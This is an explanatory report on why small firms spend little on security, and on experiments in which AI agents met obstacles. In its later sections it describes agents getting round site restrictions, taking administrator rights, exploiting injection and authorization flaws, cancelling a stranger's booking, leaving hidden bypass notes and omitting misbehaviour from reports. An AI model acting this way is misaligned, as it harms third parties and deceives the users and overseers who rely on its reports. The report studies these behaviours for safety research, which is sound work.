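Researchers often say that small firms underinvest in security, but few have tested this. In *Unaware, unfunded, untrained and unsupported*, Rombaldo Junior, Becker and Johnson (2023) reviewed research on small and medium-sized firms. The revised version covers 132 studies published between 2017 and 2024. For each common claim, they separated studies that presented new evidence from those that only repeated the claim to introduce their own work.

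Of the 132 studies, 53 discussed underinvestment or scarce resources, and 19 of these drew a conclusion about it from their own research. Only two investigated how much firms spent before concluding that it was too little. One found spending of less than £1,000 a month. The other found that spending did not rise with firm size and never exceeded £10,000 a year. Their samples were 25 and 33, according to the review's appendix.

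It is safer to say that small firms spend little on security than that they underinvest, because none of the studies set a standard for adequate spending and "underinvestment" has no clear meaning without one. A budget of £10,000 a year would be generous for a salon with five staff but meagre for a manufacturer with 200, yet the literature treats both as small or medium-sized. Economic models of optimal spending can supply a standard, but only with an estimate of the losses that the spending would prevent.

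Australian surveys support that weaker claim. *Digital Lives research*, by auDA, which runs the .au internet domain, found in 2025 that one-fifth of small businesses spent nothing on cyber security. In the same survey, IT Brief Australia reports, only 44% of sole traders had at least one security practice in place, against 89% of small businesses. The UK survey excludes sole traders, so it probably makes the smallest firms look better prepared than they are.

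Lack of money only partly explains why small firms don't take better security precautions. In Chang and colleagues' survey, about one in five respondents said that budgets and staffing prevented better precautions, and one in ten said the same of time. About three-quarters reported no shortage of any of these. Rombaldo Junior and colleagues found studies from Germany, Italy and Western Europe in which firms had money but did not allocate it to security. However, a review of South African research concluded that firms there had limited access to funds. In the UK, one small health and social care business told DSIT's interviewers that it could not simply find £18,000 for new computers.

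Some owners also think attackers will ignore them. auDA's *2026 Digital Lives of Australians report* (2026) surveyed 408 owners and managers of small businesses, including sole traders, in February and March 2026. Two in five believed they were too small for cybercriminals to target, according to techpartner.news' *Australian SMBs lacking in cyber security confidence, risk perception*. Of these, 52% also felt their size left them powerless to stop an attack, so about a fifth of the whole sample held both beliefs. Many participants in the accompanying discussions did not know that criminals often automate their attacks and hit thousands of businesses at once. Being small is even less likely to keep away an AI agent on an errand, because the agent goes to whichever salon its user wants to visit.

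It is harder to tell whether small firms are becoming more careful. The share of UK small firms that had carried out a security risk assessment fell from 48% to 41% in a year, and the share with a formal security policy fell from 59% to 52%. DSIT treats both falls as statistically significant. But the risk assessment figure was also 41% two years earlier, so the 48% may reflect a brief improvement or an unusual sample. Micro businesses improved on some measures over the same year, with the share requiring two-factor authentication, for example, rising from 35% to 43%.

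The claim that attacks on small and medium-sized firms are rising has even less support in research. Rombaldo Junior and colleagues found it in the introductions of 41 studies, none of which tested it. Their own introduction repeats another popular claim, that 60% of such firms close within six months of a cyberattack. This is hard to reconcile with the UK survey. If 42% of micro businesses are attacked each year and 60% of those close, cyberattacks would close about a quarter of all micro businesses annually. Yet 86% of the micro businesses that described their most disruptive incident were back to normal within a day. The survey misses the worst cases because it can't reach firms that have closed, but it is very unlikely to miss that many. The 60% figure might apply only to a much smaller group of severe attacks.

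The quality of the research is another reason for caution. Rombaldo Junior and colleagues counted 38 studies with fewer than 25 participants. Of the 102 that used surveys or interviews, only 19 gave a response rate, which was typically below 3%. People who agree to discuss security may well care about it more than those who decline. The reviewers also point out that researchers rely on staff to describe their firms' defences, yet conclude that the same staff know little about security.

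### Incidents that owners cannot see

The UK survey's size and random sampling avoid some of these problems, but its results still depend on what firms detect. DSIT suggests that micro and small businesses may report fewer breaches than larger ones partly because they monitor their systems less. It adds that firms may give flattering answers, and that those with serious incidents may be less willing to take part, though it has no direct evidence of this.

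Misuse of an authorization flaw is especially easy to miss, because the salon sees only an ordinary cancellation. If Ipsos rings a month after Priya's agent has taken Tom's appointment, the owner will truthfully say that she knows of no breach. Because she doesn't recognise the incident, it also cannot raise her estimate of the risk, as a known attack might.

A small firm may have good defences by the measures in DSIT's survey. Among all businesses, 81% had up-to-date malware protection, 74% had firewalls across their network and 73% restricted administrative rights to particular users. These controls protect the firm's own computers and accounts, but the missing authorization check belongs on the vendor's server. Staff training, which many firms introduce or change after a breach, mainly helps with phishing.

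Owners can easily miss such incidents, so the 1% of businesses that reported unauthorised access by outsiders doesn't show how often people exploit such flaws. The figure is also consistent with the much higher rates at which researchers find access control flaws when they examine applications directly. There are probably more incidents than firms report, but the surveys don't show how many more. Vendors are better placed to find out, because they can test their own code and search their server logs for customers who acted on other people's records. DSIT's respondents could report a vendor's findings only if the vendor had looked and then told them.

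## Why small firms spend little on security

*The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) offers a way to work out how much a firm should spend on security. By that standard, a small firm that spends nothing may be making the best choice for itself, even if its customers would gain a good deal from better protection.

### How much is worth spending

Gordon and Loeb model a firm that wants to protect one set of information, such as a customer list. A breach would cost the firm an amount L. Spending an amount z on security lowers the probability of a breach, but each pound lowers it by less than the pound before. The firm wants the lowest total of expected loss and spending:

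(probability of a breach at spending z) × L + z

Another pound spent on security is worthwhile as long as it cuts the firm's expected loss by more than a pound. If even the first pound doesn't do that, the firm does best to spend nothing.

Take an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose the probability of a breach in a year is 0.1/(0.002z + 1), which is 10% with no spending, 5% with £500 and 2.5% with £1,500. An extra pound then cuts the expected loss by 0.0002L/(0.002z + 1)². Setting this equal to one pound gives the best amount to spend:

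z = (√(0.0002L) − 1)/0.002

A firm that would lose £5,000 in a breach should spend nothing on security, because the first pound saves it exactly one pound and later pounds save less. A firm that would lose £20,000 should spend £500, which halves its expected loss from £2,000 to £1,000. Its total cost, including that spending, falls from £2,000 to £1,500.

That firm spends a quarter of the loss it would otherwise expect, which is the largest share any firm with this breach curve should spend. If s is the square root in the formula, the share is (s − 1)/s², which peaks at one quarter when s is 2. Gordon and Loeb also study curves on which spending reduces the chance of a breach faster, raising the bracket (0.002z + 1) to a power β. The highest share is then (β/(β + 1))^(β + 1), which rises from 25% towards 1/e, or about 37%, as β grows from 1. They find the same 1/e ceiling for a second family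 of curves with a quite different shape.

Gordon and Loeb left open whether the ceiling holds for every curve that meets their assumptions. A literature review in *Measuring the performance of investments in information security startups* (2024) credits Baryshnikov (2012) with a general proof. But in the model, the threat stays the same whatever the firm does. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds an attacker who also chooses how much to invest, and finds that the firm's best choice may then be to spend as much as the whole potential loss. A fixed threat is perhaps a better description of an agent that comes to a firm to book its user a haircut than of a criminal who picks targets by how well they defend themselves.

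In the second family of curves, very vulnerable information can be too expensive to protect. In one of Gordon and Loeb's examples, with $400,000 at stake, the firm should spend nothing if the probability of a breach is below about 10% or above about 70%. An owner who inherits a very insecure system from a freelancer might reasonably spend nothing on securing it, at least until she can replace it.

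The salon's main difficulty is that its spending does little to protect it from a missing authorization check, because the vendor owns the code. In the invented example, a firm should spend nothing unless it has more than £5,000 to lose. If each pound bought a twentieth as much protection, that threshold would rise to £100,000.

### Harm that falls on other people

Suppose a breach at the firm with £20,000 to lose would also cost its customers £60,000. The right amount to spend on security, given the full £80,000 loss, is £1,500, which is £1,000 more than the firm would spend to protect only itself. That extra £1,000 would reduce the customers' expected losses by £1,500 a year but the firm's own by only £500, so the firm has no financial reason to spend it. Economists call the customers' loss an externality, a cost that one party's decision puts on others who had no say in it.

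| Firm's own loss in a breach | Best spending for the firm | Best spending if customers would lose a further £60,000 |
|---|---|---|
| £5,000 | £0 | about £1,300 |
| £20,000 | £500 | £1,500 |

According to the same 2024 review, Gordon and colleagues extended the model in 2015 and found that external harm raises the right amount to spend on security by at most 37% of the expected external loss. With no security, the customers in this example would expect to lose a total of £6,000 a year, so counting their losses would add at most about £2,200.

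In *Why Information Security is Hard*, a 2001 paper that applied economics to computer security, Anderson expects problems wherever the party able to protect a system is not the one who suffers when it fails. His main example is cash machines. When a customer disputed a withdrawal, American banks had to prove the customer wrong, but in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove the bank wrong. This was almost impossible, so banks in those countries grew careless until epidemics of fraud forced them to act. American banks suffered much less fraud even though they spent less on security. The countries may have differed in other ways, but the comparison suggests that a firm's incentives can matter more than its budget.

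Anderson also cites economist Hal Varian's observation about attacks that flood a website with traffic from hijacked computers. A computer owner might happily pay $100 for software to protect her own machine, but would be unlikely to pay even $1 to stop criminals using it to attack Amazon.

With rented software, the externality arises at two points. The vendor can fix the code, but the salon has to deal with the angry customer and the empty chair. Tom loses his afternoon, although it is the salon that can choose a different vendor. The vendor could lose the salon's business and the salon could lose Tom's, so both have some reason to care. But changing vendors means moving the diary and customer records and getting staff used to a new system, so a flaw would have to be quite troublesome before a salon left over it.

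Vendors may also have good commercial reasons to release software before testing it thoroughly. Anderson points out that where a product becomes more valuable as more people adopt it, and switching is expensive, the first vendor has a large advantage. It is then rational to ship early and fix the product in later versions. He was writing about operating systems, and a single vendor is probably less likely to dominate salon software. But high switching costs alone give a new vendor reason to sign up salons quickly.

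### Buyers who cannot see the difference

If salons would pay more for secure software, a vendor could profit by supplying it, but salons can't tell which software is secure. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) analyses this problem using second-hand cars, where only the seller knows whether a car is a bad one (a "lemon").

In Anderson's example, a market has 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 lemons worth $1,000 each. Buyers who expect an even chance of either will offer $2,000. No owner of a good car will sell at that price, so only lemons are on offer, and once buyers realise this the price drops to $1,000. Akerlof shows that the market can vanish altogether. In his model, quality is spread evenly and buyers value every car at one and a half times what its owner does, so every sale could benefit both sides. But at any price, only owners who value their cars at less than that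 price will sell. The average car on offer is therefore worth half the price to its owner and three-quarters of the price to a buyer, so nobody buys.

A booking vendor has a similar problem if testing every command for missing ownership checks means charging £5 a month more than a rival that doesn't test. Both products show the same calendar in a demonstration, so a salon owner can't see what the extra £5 buys. She will probably choose the cheaper one, and the careful vendor will have to absorb the cost or cut the testing.

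Booking software differs from Akerlof's used cars in two ways. Salon owners can judge most of what they pay for, such as the calendar and the reminder messages, so they keep buying the software and only the quality they can't see suffers. A software vendor also may not know that a check is missing, whereas Akerlof's sellers know what they are selling. The vendor has little reason to find out, because testing costs money and buyers won't see the result.

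Buyers usually rely on a vendor's reputation, as many of the UK firms surveyed did when they bought from established companies. Reputation can work only if customers eventually find out which products were bad, and a salon with an unexplained cancellation seldom learns whether its software was at fault. Certification by an outside tester could help, but Anderson warns that vendors who pay for their own evaluations shop around for the most lenient evaluator.

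### Relying on other people's protection

A firm's protection may also be worth less if others stay unprotected. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) describes two firms, each of which could suffer a loss of 1,000, taken here as pounds. An unprotected firm has a 20% chance of a loss that starts on its own premises and a 10% chance of passing one to its neighbour. Protection costs £185 and prevents only losses that start on the firm's own premises.

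Paying £185 for protection reduces a firm's expected loss by £200 if its neighbour is protected, but by only £180 if it isn't, because the loss could still come through the neighbour. Each firm should therefore protect itself only if it expects the other to do so. If neither does, each has an expected loss of £280, and both would have been better off if they had both paid the £185.

The incentive shrinks further on a computer network, where one infected machine can infect all the others. With the same probabilities, a firm in a network of ten should pay no more than about £77 for protection if the other nine are unprotected. This limit falls towards zero as the number of firms grows.

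This only partly explains the salon's case. A weak password at another salon on the same booking platform doesn't make Tom's appointment any less safe. The model applies better where firms connect their systems, for instance by sharing customer records with a marketing service.

Salons that use the same software have a different problem because they can free-ride on each other's security spending. Varian shows in *System Reliability and Free Riding* that when security depends on everyone's combined effort, the party with the most to gain relative to its cost does all the work and the others do none. Suppose 1,000 salons rent the same booking system, and a £5,000 security test would save each of them £20 a year. The test is worth £20,000 a year to the group, but no salon would pay for it alone. Varian also shows that when users are identical, adding more of them raises the total effort that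 would be best for the group but doesn't change the total effort they make.

The vendor could solve this by charging every salon £5 for the test. But salons can't tell whether the test was thorough, or even whether it happened, so a dishonest vendor could take the £5 and skip the test.

### Costs that don't shrink with the firm

The worked example assumed that a firm could buy security a pound at a time, but in practice it often has to spend time or money before it gets any protection. For example, an owner has to learn what to ask a vendor, and a tester has to learn how a booking system works before looking for flaws in it. That work may take nearly as long for a salon with 300 customers as for one with 3,000.

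Gordon and Loeb mention in a note that a large enough fixed cost would stop a firm from investing at all. In the example, the firm with £20,000 to lose gained £500 by spending on security. If it first had to pay a fixed cost of £600, it should spend nothing. A firm with £80,000 of its own to lose would gain £4,500 from spending the right amount, so it would still be £3,900 ahead after paying the £600.

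Fixed costs are a plausible reason why the smallest firms do the least about security. But Gordon and Loeb offer no data on small firms, and most respondents in Chang and colleagues' Israeli survey reported no shortage of money, staff or time for better precautions. Fixed costs also strengthen the case for having the vendor do the work, since it can spread the cost of one test over all its customers.

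### When ignoring advice makes sense

Herley (2009) argues in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* that following security advice often takes users more effort than it saves them, although many security specialists think that people who ignore the advice are lazy or ignorant. Suppose an attack affects 1% of users each year and each victim spends ten hours clearing up. Averaged over all users, that comes to about one second a day. Advice that takes each user more than a second a day to follow therefore wastes more time than the attack does, even if it prevents every case.

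Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, applied the same reasoning to PayPal. He estimated fraud on its system at $8.8 million a year, or about 13 cents for each of its 70 million active users. At the US minimum wage, 13 cents pays for about a minute of a user's time per year. Banks usually refunded customers who lost money, so a customer who followed all the security advice would mostly have saved the bank money.

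A salon owner could likewise argue that an afternoon spent questioning a vendor about its server is hard to justify, since the UK survey found that the worst security incident of the year typically costs a firm like hers nothing. Low spending alone therefore doesn't prove that anything has gone wrong.

Herley's objection is strongest against advice that takes everyone's time every day to spare a few people a modest loss. It is much weaker against fixing the server, because a programmer writes the ownership check once and honest customers never notice it. Suppose a booking service has 10,000 customers, and 1% of them lose an hour each year because of a missing check. They lose 100 hours a year in total, so a programmer who could fix the flaw in 20 hours would save time overall within months.

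The calculation also depends on how often incidents happen. If the attack in Herley's example affected 5% of users instead of 1%, it would justify spending about five seconds a day on prevention. Owners who were right to ignore a rare risk could therefore be wrong to ignore it once it becomes more common.

### Why criminals left small services alone

Many badly protected firms and people seem to escape harm. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) attributes this to the economics of crime. Knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally get a thief into their bank account, but learning the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth. Some of these firms and people may have been harmed without anyone noticing, but the argument about costs doesn't depend on how many.

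Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, argues that a criminal who works for money has to choose a target, get access to something and turn that access into money. The average gain must exceed the average cost across all attempts, including failed ones.

Criminals have difficulty choosing profitable targets. If one target in 10,000 would be profitable, and a criminal needs one attempt in 20 to succeed, he has to find a visible sign that is about 500 times more common among profitable targets than among the rest. Turning access into money is also difficult. Even a stolen bank password has limited value, because banks can reverse most transfers and the thief needs accomplices to move the money somewhere it can't be recovered. Tom's haircut appointment is worth still less because a thief would struggle to sell it.

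Attackers also have less to gain from software with few users. In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) calculate the value of an attack as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding the flaw and working out how to use it. An application with 10,000 users is probably cheaper to attack than one with 10 million, but not 1,000 times cheaper. Suppose a criminal takes £1 from each user. If attacking the large application costs £500,000, he makes a profit of £9.5 million. If attacking the small one costs £20,000, he loses £10,000, even though its security is far worse.

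Most of these constraints don't apply to an agent running an errand. Priya has already chosen the salon, so the agent doesn't have to search for a profitable target. It can use her account, so it doesn't have to break through the login. She wants the ten o'clock appointment itself, so the agent doesn't have to turn anything into money. A few more attempts take very little of her time or money. Herley acknowledges that the profit constraint disappears if an attack costs nothing, and his argument covers only attackers who want money.

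Salon customers have always had reasons to want somebody else's appointment, but most lacked the skill to take it through the booking system's API. Criminals with that skill had little interest in a haircut appointment. An AI agent can now supply the skill to a customer who wants the appointment. This weakens the protection that small firms got from running obscure services, though how much depends on how often agents use such flaws. The number of errands also limits the harm, because a customer's agent needs only one appointment, while a criminal who finds a profitable flaw can use it on every customer in the database.

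### What automated scanning already reached

Small sites have always been exposed to some kinds of attack. Herley distinguishes attacks that need effort for each victim from those, such as mass phishing, whose cost hardly rises with the number of victims. At a 2010 workshop reported in Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*, he said that with the second kind, "you attack everyone as often as possible." A criminal who knows of a flaw in a popular WordPress plugin can write one program that tries the flaw on every site it finds, whether the site belongs to a salon or a bank.

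This is a serious objection to any general claim that obscurity protected small firms, but it has less force for authorization flaws in unusual software. To find one in a booking system that a freelancer built for a single salon, someone typically has to open an account or two, learn what the commands do and work out which records belong to whom. Anyone targeting a thousand salons with different systems used to have to repeat that work for each one.

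The protection of obscurity therefore depended more on how many firms used the software than on how small each firm was. A salon with five staff that rented its software from a vendor with 10,000 client firms never had this protection, because a flaw in the vendor's server could expose all 10,000. The protection also depended on the type of flaw, since one that let a stranger download a whole customer list might be worth a criminal's effort, but one that only let him cancel appointments rarely would be.

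Carlini and colleagues argue that language models will make it cheap for criminals to find simple flaws in software with few users, and that criminals can tolerate the models' mistakes because a 10% failure rate loses them only about 10% of the value. Obscure services would then lose some of their protection even if no agent ever misbehaved on an errand. Criminals would still have little reason to look for flaws that earn them nothing, even if finding them was cheap. Errands therefore add the most risk where a flaw is worthless to a criminal but useful to another customer, such as one that lets a customer get into a full class or take a popular Saturday appointment.

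## Experiments on agents that meet an obstacle

An AI agent can supply the skill needed to exploit a booking flaw, but this doesn't show whether it would do so unasked. Jha and colleagues at Cornell University tested something similar in a study published in May 2026. They gave agents harmless tasks, introduced an ordinary error and recorded what the agents did. In 1,297 of 2,000 runs with an error (65%), the agent took, or at least planned, an action that the researchers rated as a medium- or high-severity risk.

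### Seven ordinary errors

Jha and colleagues used five agent systems, which provide the scaffolding around a model. These were OpenAI's Codex, Magentic-One, Claw Code, the HAL Generalist Agent and, in a pilot of 80 runs, Claude Code. Nearly half the runs used GPT-5 as the model. The rest used GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, three sizes of GPT-5.4, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, xAI's Grok 4.20 and, in the pilot, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.

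The requests were typical of office work, such as summarizing a file in two sentences or giving the main findings from data on a web page. For the web tasks, the researchers copied pages and served the copies inside the test environment so that agents would not burden the real sites with traffic. The agents could still reach the rest of the internet.

An early trial run shows why the researchers were careful. A GPT-5.2 agent that couldn't find a text file on a researcher's website read every text file in the researcher's public code collections instead. One of them contained a well-known AI safety test with questions about biological weapons. OpenAI blocked the account, and the matter reached the university's administration and campus security.

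Each request also had a version without errors. The 406 successful runs of these versions included one behaviour graded medium severity and none graded high. The rates for the versions with errors were as follows.

| Error | Runs | Share with a medium- or high-severity behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Web: site refuses because of too many requests | 180 | 91.7% |
| Computer: protected file needs administrator rights | 180 | 89.4% |
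| Computer: file is missing | 180 | 80.6% |
| Computer: permission denied | 180 | 80.0% |
| Web: page is missing | 840 | 69.5% |
| Web: page loads without the requested details | 180 | 14.4% |
| Computer: script needs a missing component | 180 | 10.6% |

These figures leave out the Claude Code pilot. The missing page accounts for 840 of the 1,920 runs, but this hardly distorts the overall rate, since the unweighted average of the seven rates is 62%.

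The two low rates may arise because the agent can still give the user an answer. If a script fails because a component is missing, the agent can report the failure, and if half a page loads, it can summarise that half. With the other five errors, an honest agent has little or nothing to deliver. Jha and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but it fits all seven errors. If it is right, Priya's wording could matter. When the diary is full, an agent can give a satisfactory answer to "Is there anything at ten on Saturday?" but not to "get me ten o'clock on Saturday".

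Rewording a request without changing its goal made less difference. For each task, the highest and lowest rates across wordings differed by 3 to 17 percentage points.

### Whose system the agents touched

Many of these behaviours would not affect a salon. Jha and colleagues sorted them into 13 types, and their counts for GPT-5 total 1,108 medium- or high-severity instances. About 41% concerned the user's own files, permissions and private data, such as reading unrelated documents or taking administrator rights. About 39% involved other people or their online services. Most of the rest were false reports to the user or actions that weakened protection of the user's own connection.

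Of the instances that reached outside the user's machine, 192 involved contacting third parties without being asked, 176 involved searching websites far beyond the requested page, and the other 65 involved getting round a site's restrictions. However, the agents' email tool only simulated sending, some messages were drafts, and an audit of outgoing connections found no unauthorised contact with real outsiders.

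Getting round a site's restrictions is the behaviour closest to the salon's case. Of the 65 instances, 44 came from the 72 GPT-5 runs in which the site refused because of too many requests. Even with the same model, the rate varied widely between agent systems. The HAL agent got round the restrictions in 17 of its 18 runs, and Codex in only two of 18. But Codex often misbehaved in another way, making a false or unsupported claim in 14 of its 18 runs.

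Even these 44 instances, which could include repeated requests after a refusal, differ from the use of an authorization flaw. The user was entitled to read the file, so an agent that got round the limit might burden the site but took nothing from anyone else. An agent that cancels Tom's appointment, by contrast, changes a stranger's record.

In the experiment with the permission error, Jha and colleagues had set up the user's computer so that the agent could take administrator rights without a password. Like the salon's server, the computer would therefore allow something that nobody had told the agent it could do. In 22 of 72 GPT-5 runs, the agent used those rights, tried to or planned to. The user had asked for the file's contents, so some users would call this good service, but Tom would hardly see losing his appointment that way.

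In their final reports to the user, agents disclosed only 51% of their medium- and high-severity misbehaviours. Some of the omissions were plans or failed attempts that the user might not care about, but the reports also left out 41% of the misbehaviours that succeeded. Priya could easily receive a message that she is booked for ten o'clock without learning how the hour became free.

### How far to trust the grading

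A language model graded the runs against written definitions of each behaviour. When human experts rechecked 260 of its findings, they agreed with it on the type of behaviour in 96.5% of cases and on its severity in 89.2%.

A check with a different model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave less support to the original grades. Jha and colleagues used it to regrade 150 runs in which the original grader had found an unsafe behaviour, and it also found one in 82% of them. If Gemini was right in every disagreement and the same share held for all the runs, the headline figure would fall from 65% to about 53%. This estimate doesn't account for unsafe runs that the original grader passed as safe.

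The error-free runs show that the grader wasn't marking ordinary work as dangerous. They are a weaker check than they seem, though, because they were successful and mostly much shorter, so the grader had little to misjudge.

Severity ratings are partly a matter of opinion, even when the grader is accurate. An unsent email to a stranger could be rated medium, and so could advising the user to loosen a file's permissions. The figure for actions that harm someone else is probably well below 65%, but it can't be calculated from the published counts because one run can contain several behaviours, and affected runs contained two on average.

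### More capable models and longer reasoning

Five of the 13 behaviours became more frequent with each newer OpenAI model from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, and with each larger size of GPT-5.4. They included searching websites far beyond the requested page and getting round the sites' restrictions. All five require skill or ingenuity, so older models may simply have been less able to do them. Jha and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for a trend is limited, because most pairings of a model with an agent system had only 84 runs with errors.

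A more capable model can still do better overall. In the pilot, which used four of the seven errors, Claude Opus 4.8 showed a medium- or high-severity behaviour in 53 of its 80 runs (66%). That is lower than the other models' average of 83% on the same four errors, although it is similar to the total across all seven. Sampling error would not readily explain the gap, but some of it may be due to the different agent system in which Opus 4.8 ran. Opus 4.8 failed to disclose 32% of these behaviours, compared with about half for all the models. Jha and colleagues nonetheless judged its unsafe behaviour more capable and creative than that of the others.

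Jha and colleagues ran GPT-5 at four levels of reasoning effort and found unsafe behaviour at every level. As effort rose, the model generally became more likely to get round a site's restrictions, take elevated rights and weaken the security of a connection.

*RecreationWorld* (2026) also compares models. Its agents had to recreate software by exploring how it behaved, and the researchers counted attempts at forbidden shortcuts, such as reaching outside networks or opening protected files. GLM-5.3 had the highest average in all four categories, with 1.57 times as many network attempts per run as the next model. The count includes blocked and repeated attempts, so a few runs with many attempts can raise a model's average. Such differences may depend as much on how a developer trained its model as on the model's ability.

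Jha and colleagues also quote Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview (a system card is a developer's account of a model's tests and risks). In it, Anthropic warns that more capable models can do greater harm when they misunderstand what a user wants. The warning concerns how bad an incident could be, not how often incidents happen. The experiments give fairly good reason to think that more capable models are better at finding workarounds. It is much less clear whether they look for workarounds more often, and developers have since released newer models than any that Jha and colleagues studied.

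### A planted flaw on 30 websites

Jha and colleagues put obstacles in front of their agents but planted no flaw for them to find. The security company Truffle Security planted one in a test it describes in *LLM Safety Tests*. It built 30 mock websites named after large corporations such as Amazon, Boeing and Walmart, and asked an agent to find an article on each. The agent could not run code, and its only tool fetched web pages.

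The page that should have listed the article always returned an error. The error message revealed an injection flaw, which lets a visitor's input alter the commands a site sends to its database. The agent could get the article only by exploiting this flaw. Truffle Security ran each test 30 times with Claude Opus 4.6 and 30 times with Claude Sonnet 4.5, for a total of 1,800 runs.

Each hidden article contained a unique code, and Truffle Security counted a run as an exploit if the code appeared in the agent's answer. Grading therefore required no judgement about severity. A run in which the agent broke in but didn't pass on the code would not have been counted, so this measure is more likely to miss an exploit than to record a false one.

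*Protect Your Website*, a promotional post on the freelancing platform Contra, gives a figure of 70% across the 1,800 runs, presumably the share in which the agent used the flaw. The post is second-hand, so it is weak support for the figure, and it doesn't give separate figures for the two models. Jha and colleagues also cite the broader finding that agents repeatedly exploited the flaw even though they had only a research task.

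To exploit an injection flaw, an agent has to send input that no honest customer would send, whereas an improper cancellation, which exploits an authorization flaw, looks like any other. Truffle Security tested several other weaknesses separately, but it does not list a missing ownership check among them. The error message in the main test made the problem easy to notice, but nothing on the salon's page shows that the server will cancel anyone's appointment. An agent would have to discover that by trying it or by looking closely at how the page and the server communicate.

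### Instructions to keep going

Agent builders often tell their agents to be persistent, because persistence helps with ordinary failures. *Emergent Cyber Behavior*, by the AI security company Irregular, describes what such instructions can lead to in a simulated firm whose agents did research, writing and file backups. Irregular gave the agents no instructions about security, but told them that tasks were urgent or that they should work creatively around obstacles.

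In one scenario, a user wanted a fact from a document that only administrators could read. The agent assigned to fetch it first reported that it had no access. A second agent, which managed the work and had instructions not to take no for an answer, kept demanding success and eventually ordered the first agent to exploit vulnerabilities, although no person had asked for an attack. The first agent found a flaw, gained administrator access and returned the answer.

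In another scenario, an agent managing a backup server responded to a blocked download by trying to turn off the server's malware protection. Irregular says the agent was likely to refuse at this point and persisted only in some runs. These examples show that the behaviour is possible. Measuring the effect of the urgent wording would require repeating the same tasks without it.

Jha and colleagues made a roughly similar comparison in the Claude Code pilot. They did 40 runs with a setting that makes the agent continue until it reaches the user's goal, and 40 without it. The runs with the setting produced 52 medium- or high-severity behaviours, compared with 39 in the runs without it. The difference could be due to chance.

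One run shows how the setting can work. The agent met a block on part of the network, stopped and recorded what it had found. The setting then prompted it to continue, and it bypassed the block to look for a dataset that had never existed. It also saved a note on how to bypass the block where later agents could read it, and did not mention the note in its final report.

### A test with a missing ownership check

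Aikido Security, another security company, published an experiment in August 2026 that does test BOLA directly, using a mock gym-booking site modelled on the Australian case. According to The Hacker News' *Claude Opus 4.6 Bypasses Gym Booking Limit* (2026), the site had two flaws. Its page stopped members from booking more than seven days ahead, but the server didn't enforce the limit. The server also let any logged-in member cancel anyone's reservation.

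Aikido held ten conversations with Claude Opus 4.6, running in an agent system called OpenClaw. No message asked the agent to exploit a flaw, but it booked beyond the seven-day limit in nine of the conversations. In two conversations, it cancelled another member's confirmed booking before stopping on its own.

In one of those two runs, the agent made the cancellation to check whether the server would refuse it, and the first person on the waitlist was promoted. The agent said in a message afterwards that the cancellation was a test and conceded that "one real member did lose their spot".

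Ten runs are enough to show that a commercial model will do this, but too few to show how often. The 95% confidence interval for two out of ten is about 3% to 56%. The gap between nine runs and two is harder to attribute to chance. The model may have been more willing to break an impersonal booking limit than to take away somebody's place. But several opening messages mentioned the seven-day restriction, which would have drawn attention to that flaw, and there may have been fewer occasions when a cancellation would have helped.

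The main weakness of the experiment is the wording of the opening messages. As The Hacker News points out, all ten directed the agent to examine the site's API or the server behind it, and Aikido published no comparison with a plain request to book a class. Most salon customers would never mention an API, and an agent told to study one is much more likely to discover that it can cancel a stranger's booking, even though nobody asked it to do that.

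TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 4.6 Found a Gym API Flaw* (2026) reports that the model ran without extended reasoning, and that Aikido's researchers expected more reasoning to produce more refusals. Jha and colleagues' results with GPT-5 give some reason to doubt this, although other models may respond differently. Aikido tested one version of OpenClaw on one site, and 168 more versions had come out by late August.

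Anthropic had noticed a similar tendency before it released Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Its system card said the model could be "overly agentic", which TechRepublic explains as taking risky actions without first asking permission. The card also reported that the model refused 0.04% of a set of difficult but harmless requests, compared with 0.83% for Opus 4.5 and 8.50% for Sonnet 4.5. These percentages don't show that Opus 4.6 is more likely to misuse a flaw, because refusing a request is different from stopping partway through a task.

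*ScopeBench* (2026) includes 30 tasks on mock web applications, and in three of them an agent could reach another customer's data. The agents are conducting authorised security tests, and the benchmark measures whether they stay within the limits the client sets. This is useful for firms that hire AI testers, but because the agents have been told to look for flaws, the results can't show what an agent would do during an ordinary task such as booking a haircut.

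### From a test environment to a booking page

All these experiments made obstacles or flaws much more common than they are in everyday use, where an agent that finds a ten o'clock appointment free will book it and stop. The 65% figure from Jha and colleagues applies only to runs that met an error, and their error-free runs were almost entirely clean.

*Permission Denied* (2026) tested coding agents under security restrictions of different strictness. Under a strict policy, the system blocked at least one action in 675 of 2,051 trials (33%). The share was 14.4% for tasks that the restrictions didn't affect and 67.8% for tasks that they made impossible. This suggests that agents run into restrictions far less often when they can finish the job without crossing them. These rates can't be compared directly with Jha and colleagues' because they count attempts that the system stopped, many of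 which were probably innocent.

When agents met a network restriction, they seldom gave up at once. Trials where this happened averaged 10.5 network refusals, compared with 1.4 for refusals over administrator rights. Five tasks produced half of all the blocked actions, so the average may reflect those tasks more than how agents generally behave.

Making agents give up after a fixed number of steps would have prevented some meltdowns, because runs with unsafe behaviour tended to be longer, but it would also have cut short some successful runs. Jha and colleagues calculated that stopping every agent after ten steps would have prevented 20% of the meltdowns in the main study and cut short 11% of the successful error-free runs. Stopping after three steps would have prevented 70% of the meltdowns but cut short half the successful runs.

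A real customer's agent also has choices that the experiments removed, such as offering Priya half past eleven or asking her what to do. In Jha and colleagues' tests, nobody was there to answer a question. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) makes this restriction explicit and gives agents everyday office tasks that they can complete fully only by touching something protected, such as an unapproved payment or records under a hold. Nobody can give permission during the task, so the agent must either stop short and report or break the rule. This is a good test of whether agents respect rules, but it leaves out the easy compromises that settle most booking problems.

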